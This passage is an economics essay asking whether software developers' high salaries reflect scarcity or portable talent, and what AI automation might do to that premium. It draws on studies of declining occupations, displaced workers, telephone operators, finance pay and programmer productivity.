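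People disagree about which software tasks require expertise, so it is hard to say which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth. Many developers spent years learning to write code, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the harder part is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Autor and Thompson's measure would not settle the disagreement, because it treats plain language as a sign of simple work. "Find out what the customer needs" contains no rare words, yet projects fail because someone did it badly.

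If AI takes over nearly all tasks, the formula gives anything from a more than fourfold rise in pay to a 95 percent cut, a range too wide to be a useful prediction. Pay could rise that much only if every piece of software still needed a qualified person for some small part of the work. Laws or customers might require this. Pay would then depend on how many people could qualify.

Without such a requirement, the cost of AI sets a ceiling on pay. In Kunst's model, when a machine and a craft worker can do the same task equally well, the worker can earn no more than the machine costs, however long the training took. If a developer charges $60 for an hour's work and an AI system can do the same work for $5 of computing, the developer has to accept about $5 or find other work. A larger market for software would not help, because customers would buy more computing instead of hiring more people.

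Autor and Thompson's model assumes that people always keep part of every job, so it doesn't apply when technology can do all of a job's tasks. In that case, telephone operators are a more relevant precedent than bookkeeping clerks. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that jobs declined most where technology reached all of an occupation's tasks.

AI could also take over the simpler tasks first and the expert ones later. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation's pay keeps rising until machines reach its hardest task. Something similar happened to compositors. Their pay rose after the Linotype took over the slowest part of their work, and about seventy years later computers took over the parts that had required a printer. METR's figures suggest that AI is advancing to longer and harder software tasks much faster than typesetting machines improved. Steady or rising pay for experienced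 developers is therefore poor evidence that their premium is safe, because pay would look the same shortly before a fall.

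## Do high salaries reflect scarcity or talent?

Experienced developers whose pay has held up so far may wonder how much of it they could earn in other work. As the opening section explained, talent carries over to other work, but knowledge of one process is worth much less there.

Pay that rewards general talent should therefore respond to change differently from pay that rewards a scarce skill:

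| What happens | If pay rewards general talent | If pay rewards a scarce skill |
|---|---|---|
| The occupation declines | People earn nearly as much in other work | People who leave take a large pay cut |
| More people train for the work | The ablest mostly keep their pay | Pay falls for everyone with the skill |
| The skill goes out of date | Able people learn the next one and keep their lead | People who mastered the old skill lose most |

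Most high salaries probably reflect both scarcity and talent. Suppose a developer earns $130,000 in a country where the typical worker earns $50,000, and could earn $100,000 in the best job available outside software. The developer's premium over the typical worker is $80,000. The developer would keep $50,000 of that after changing occupation. The other $30,000 is economic rent in the broad sense, because it depends on staying in software.

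These shares are hard to measure directly because few developers move to their next best job while software pays well. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other occupations, especially ones that declined.

### When an occupation declines

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedes aged 25 to 36 in 1985 for the next 28 years. It counted occupations as declining if they had lost at least a quarter of their American jobs since the mid-1980s. American records suited this because they distinguish 401 occupations. For example, they separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew.

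People in declining occupations had less education than other workers, and the men among them had scored lower on the Swedish military's tests of cognitive and other skills. A simple comparison would have mixed the effects of decline with those of ability. Edin and colleagues instead compared people of the same sex with similar age, education, earnings and place of residence, and the differences in test scores nearly disappeared.

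| Compared with | Earnings lost, 1986–2013 | Working time lost | Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people elsewhere | 5% | 2% (about six months) | 11 points lower |
| Similar people in similar occupations and industries | 2% | 1% (about two months) | 4.5 points lower |

These losses are small, which suggests that most people could keep their earning power when they changed occupation. Such changes were also common. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013.

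But the Swedish result is weaker evidence for talent than it looks. In 1985 people in the declining occupations earned about as much as everyone else, so on average they had no premium to lose. A typist who moves to another job at ordinary pay doesn't show what would happen to a developer earning two and a half times the typical wage. Gradual decline also gives employers time to shrink an occupation by hiring less and waiting for people to retire. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, where their estimates were less precise.

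The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation did much worse, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. A simple model in which people can change jobs freely predicts instead that the best typists lose most, because few of them are also the best cashiers. The data fit better if able people find it easier to get established in a new occupation. This is the study's best evidence that general talent matters, though low earners may also have lost more because they were the first to lose their jobs.

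### People who lost their jobs

Average pay for a whole occupation includes many people who were never out of work. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, studied Americans who had lost a job through no fault of their own. They measured how quickly each occupation was changing by how much the share of its job advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose between 2007 and 2017. People from the fastest-changing occupations had the largest falls in earnings. Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, a figure that depends on their model of how people look for work.

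New jobs in people's old occupations often required skills they lacked, so they moved to occupations where employers still wanted what they knew but paid less for it. In a summary of their research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska add that the larger losses came from people who changed occupation. More education gave no extra protection. Each additional standard deviation of change in computer requirements went with a further loss of about 3 percent, both for people with at least 14 years of schooling and for people with less.

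The American economists Christopher Huckfeldt and Sarah Bana found similar patterns. Huckfeldt found that people who changed occupation after losing a job initially lost more than twice as much in earnings as those who returned to their old one. Bana found that people who lost their jobs did worse if their occupation was shrinking in their state. When an occupation's growth rate was about 4 percentage points lower, they were out of work 16 percent longer and earned 9 percent less a week in their next job.

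All this fits the prediction for a scarce skill better than the one for general talent. But people don't change occupation at random. If weaker workers are less likely to find another job in their old field, Huckfeldt's comparison overstates what an able person would lose by moving.

These larger losses are compatible with the small Swedish average. If one worker in ten loses their job and earns 30 percent less as a result, while the other nine lose nothing, the average loss is 3 percent. A developer deciding how much to save should probably give more weight to the possible 30 percent loss than to the average.

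### Telephone operators

A telephone operator's skill could lose its local market almost overnight. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, went city by city installing dial equipment that let callers make their own connections. The equipment eventually replaced most local operators in over half of the network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city switched to dial.

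Feigenbaum and Gross used census records and family trees to trace women over ten years, including those who had married and changed their names. They compared telephone operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. They then checked whether the differences between the two groups varied between cities with and without dial equipment.

In cities that had changed over, operators who had been older than 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later. Women of all ages who had been operators in those cities and still had jobs were in occupations that paid 5 to 6 percent less than those of operators elsewhere.

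That loss was large relative to the operators' pay premium, which was itself modest. In cities without dial equipment, women who had been operators ten years earlier worked in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than those of similar women. In cities with dial equipment, the difference was only about 2 percent. So automation removed roughly 70 percent of the premium, even before counting the women who had stopped working. The pay figures are rough because they use the median earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, not what each woman earned.

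Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have jobs as before. Many became typists or secretaries, at wages similar to an operator's, though others took lower-paid work such as serving food. So the local economy was creating jobs that many operators could presumably have done, yet the existing operators still fared worse. A 1933 survey followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 and other employers had hired 33, but more than a third had not been hired by anyone.

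The case of telephone operators shows that workers can lose most of a pay premium when they leave the job. Few people would say the work required rare talent, so we can't infer from this case how exceptional people would fare.

### The best-paid people in an occupation

If pay differences within an occupation reflect general talent, the best-paid people should adapt most easily when the work changes. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on this from American earnings records for 1978 to 2016.

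Like Liu and colleagues, they matched task descriptions with the text of patents, but they first had a language model sort the tasks into routine and non-routine ones. They call a technology labour-saving if its patent resembles routine tasks, which machines can usually take over, and labour-augmenting if its patent resembles non-routine tasks, which the technology usually helps people do. They then compared the later earnings of people with similar ages and pay histories whose jobs differed in their exposure to these patents.

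The table shows the estimated effect on earnings over five years when exposure rises from the median to the 90th percentile of workers.

| Group | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| People already in the job | down 2.2–2.9% | down 1.0–1.7% |
| New entrants, relative to people already there | no clear effect | up 2.4–4.1% |
| Best-paid 5% in the occupation | similar to other workers | down 4.6% |
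| Lower-paid half of the occupation | similar to other workers | almost none |

Labour-augmenting technology raised the total pay of affected groups, mainly because employers hired more people. Newcomers gained, but older and better-paid workers lost. The best-paid 5 percent also became 3.8 percentage points more likely to lose their job and a large part of their earnings. Kogan and colleagues conclude that these workers had earned part of their high pay by mastering the old technology.

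The result probably isn't explained by the fact that high earners often fall back after an unusually good year. Kogan and colleagues compared high earners with equally well-paid people whose work was less exposed to new technology, and the result held when they ranked people by two years' earnings instead of one.

The loss is small compared with the lead these workers had. Suppose someone earns $200,000 in an occupation where the median is $100,000. A 4.6 percent loss lowers their pay to $190,800, so one wave of technology has removed about a tenth of their lead over the median. The rest could come from talent, but also from seniority, a generous employer or skills that the technology did not affect.

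In Sweden, by contrast, the lowest-paid people in an occupation lost most. The two studies probably measure different kinds of change. Edin and colleagues looked at shrinking occupations, where workers needed to find other work. Labour-augmenting technology made occupations grow but changed what people in them had to know. General ability may help someone leave a shrinking occupation, while years of practice with an old method are worth little once employers have adopted a new one. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Kogan and colleagues found that labour-saving technology hurt high and low earners about equally.

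### More computer scientists

If the pay premium comes from scarcity, it should shrink as the number of workers rises. But a rise in numbers is a poor test of whether the premium reflects talent, because the new workers may be talented too. American firms that recruit computer scientists from abroad, for example, presumably choose able ones.

*Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (2015), by the economist John Bound and colleagues, uses a model to estimate what would have happened if firms could have hired no more foreigners than in 1994. In 2004, computer scientists' pay would have been 2.8 to 3.8 percent higher. The field would have employed 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans, but its total employment would have been 3.8 to 9.0 percent lower.

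A later study by Bound, Khanna and Morales had similar results. According to the University Record, the University of Michigan's newspaper, pay in 2001 would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher without the inflow, which also lowered prices and raised information technology output by about 2 percent.

Both models assume that employers will hire more computer scientists only if pay falls, so a larger supply has to lower pay. The models estimate that this effect is small, partly because many Americans went into other occupations, which limited the growth of the workforce. Their moves also provide some evidence of portable ability, because at least some of their skills had to be useful elsewhere.

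A small rise in supply also can't show what a very large one would do. By the wage formula from the opening section, with an elasticity of demand of one, pay of 2.5 times the typical wage would fall to the typical wage if there were 2.5 times as many developers. With an elasticity of three, it would take almost 16 times as many. Foreign recruitment in these years came nowhere near either figure, but a technology that let many more people produce software might come close.

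### Skills that go out of date

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray measured how quickly employers change the skills they ask for. For each skill, they calculated the share of an occupation's job advertisements that mentioned it in 2007 and in 2019, then added up the changes, counting rises and falls alike. If one skill drops from 60 to 20 percent of advertisements and another rises from 0 to 50 percent, the occupation scores 0.9. Technical jobs were among the fastest to change.

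Graduates in applied technical subjects, such as computer science and engineering, had their largest pay advantage over other graduates when they started work. That advantage shrank by more than half in their first ten years of work. These graduates also tended to leave fast-changing occupations as they gained experience.

Much of the starting premium seems to reward up-to-date skills, because a person's general ability doesn't halve between 25 and 35. Those skills are scarce until younger graduates arrive with newer ones. People still learn from experience, but in a fast-changing job that learning has to make up for knowledge that is no longer useful.

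The premium could also shrink because other graduates catch up. Suppose a computer science graduate starts at $70,000 and a history graduate at $50,000, a gap of 40 percent. If they earn $108,000 and $90,000 ten years later, the gap is 20 percent, even though the computer scientist's pay has risen by more than half. Some history graduates will have become lawyers or managers by then, and those careers pay more in later years. Leaving a technical job can also reflect talent, since some who leave go into management.

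### The rise, fall and return of pay in finance

The ability of a large workforce changes slowly, so talent alone can't easily explain a pay premium that changes quickly. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef traced pay in American finance over almost a century in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012). Finance paid very well until the early 1930s, then lost its lead, and began to regain it around 1980. In 1990 people in finance earned about as much as people with the same education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50 percent more, and the premium for top executives had reached 250 percent.

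Pay in finance was higher when regulation was lighter. Deregulation let firms do more complicated and profitable business, which raised demand for people who could do it. Philippon and Reshef estimate that greater risk to earnings accounts for about half of the increase in finance's average pay premium, so only part of the increase can be a reward for scarcity or talent.

However, the people in finance also changed. The industry hired more highly educated workers as it deregulated, and they may have been more talented than other people with the same degrees. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée measured talent in France using results from the competitive exams that engineering schools use to select students. In *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium* (2019), they found that pay rose more steeply with talent in finance than in other industries.

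The American and French findings are compatible if deregulation created the opportunity to earn so much and talent helped determine who took that opportunity. Even the most gifted banker in 1970 could not have earned the premium of 2006, because the business that paid for it hardly existed yet.

### The same developer in another country or company

*Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston than Hyderabad?* (Michael Clemens, 2013) separates the effect of location on pay from the effect of talent. An Indian software company had applied for American visas for some of its staff, and the US government chose among the applications by lottery, so chance decided which of these similar workers could go. Those who worked in the United States earned several times as much as they would have earned in India, and most of the pay gap between the two countries came from location.

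This is strong evidence that a higher salary in America than in India doesn't necessarily reflect greater talent. Visa limits are an entry barrier that helps keep the gap open. But they may not account for the whole gap, because a developer may produce more in Houston, where customers are nearby and a small improvement to a large company's software can be worth a great deal. The lottery also can't explain why one developer in Houston earns more than another.

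Pay gaps between companies are harder to interpret because companies choose whom to hire. If a developer moves from a bank that pays $120,000 to a technology company that pays $180,000, the extra $60,000 can't reflect a sudden increase in talent. The technology company may have more profit to share, or may pay well to keep its staff. But it may also have chosen this developer ahead of a hundred others at the bank, most of whom could not get the same offer.

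Able people seem to gather in certain companies. In *Firming Up Inequality* (2019), Jae Song and colleagues found that about two thirds of the growth in American earnings inequality between 1978 and 2013 came from growing differences between companies' average pay. This happened mainly because high earners increasingly worked with one another and at high-paying companies. The premium a company would pay any given worker changed much less. High earners aren't necessarily the most talented people, but the result is a reason not to treat every pay gap between companies as rent.

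### The case for talent

The most direct argument that high salaries reflect talent is that some programmers get far more done than others. Harold Sackman, Warren Erikson and Eugene Grant compared twelve experienced programmers in a 1968 experiment and reported that the slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest to find and correct errors. This famous figure is a poor guide to how much programmers ordinarily differ, because it compares the two extremes of a very small group, and because some of the programmers worked directly at a computer while others had to submit their programs and wait for results.

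Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister later ran programming contests for hundreds of developers, which they described in *Peopleware* (1987). The best performers were about ten times as good as the worst. The better half did about twice as well as the rest but earned less than 10 percent more. Developers from the same company also tended to perform alike, which could mean that good developers choose the same employers or that a quiet office and sensible management help everyone.

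If these contests measured useful ability, employers were paying for only a small part of it. A developer's salary seems to have depended mostly on the going rate for developers. This may be partly because employers find talent hard to recognise, as IBM's aptitude test showed in the 1960s. But contests reward speed on a small, well-defined task, which may have little to do with choosing a sensible design for a large system.

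The value of talent also depends on how many people use the result. A good program can reach millions of users at almost no extra cost, much as television gave the best entertainers a larger audience. A developer who makes a popular product slightly better may therefore be worth far more than one who writes equally good code for a small firm. This could explain some of the highest salaries in software, but not the median salary.

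Able people also choose well-paid fields, which makes the pay in those fields look like a reward for ability. In Edin and colleagues' unadjusted Swedish data, men in occupations that later declined had scored 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower on the military's tests. A shortage can start this process. When pay rises because employers need programmers, able students become more likely to choose computer science, and a few years later programmers are more able on average. Their talent is real and they can use it in other work, even though scarcity first raised the pay.

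### How much of a high salary is portable?

The visa lottery is the strongest evidence that similarly talented people can earn very different pay. The case of the telephone operators is good evidence that workers can lose most of a pay premium when their job disappears, though the operators' premium was small. The history of finance fits the same explanation but is less conclusive, because the workforce changed along with its pay.

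The evidence from patents and from workers who lost their jobs supports a more limited conclusion, that part of a skilled worker's pay is for knowing particular methods. The higher pay that technical graduates earn early in their careers is weaker evidence for this, because other graduates may have caught up. Studies of foreign recruitment add little about talent, because they use models built on the assumption that extra workers reduce pay.

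The Swedish evidence gives the best support for the idea that workers' ability carries over to other jobs, but it comes mostly from people who earned ordinary wages. The programming contests show that developers differ greatly in performance, but not that employers pay them accordingly. Scarcity therefore seems the better explanation of why developers as a group earn so much more than the typical worker. Talent probably matters more for which developers earn the most and how well each would do after leaving the field. None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of what share of developers' high pay is due to scarcity or talent.

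A high salary can reflect both scarcity and talent, and a talented person can still lose much of it. The developer in the opening example, who earns $130,000, would still earn $100,000 after leaving software, but only if the next best job still paid that much. If that job were in accounting, law or product management, AI could reduce its pay at the same time.
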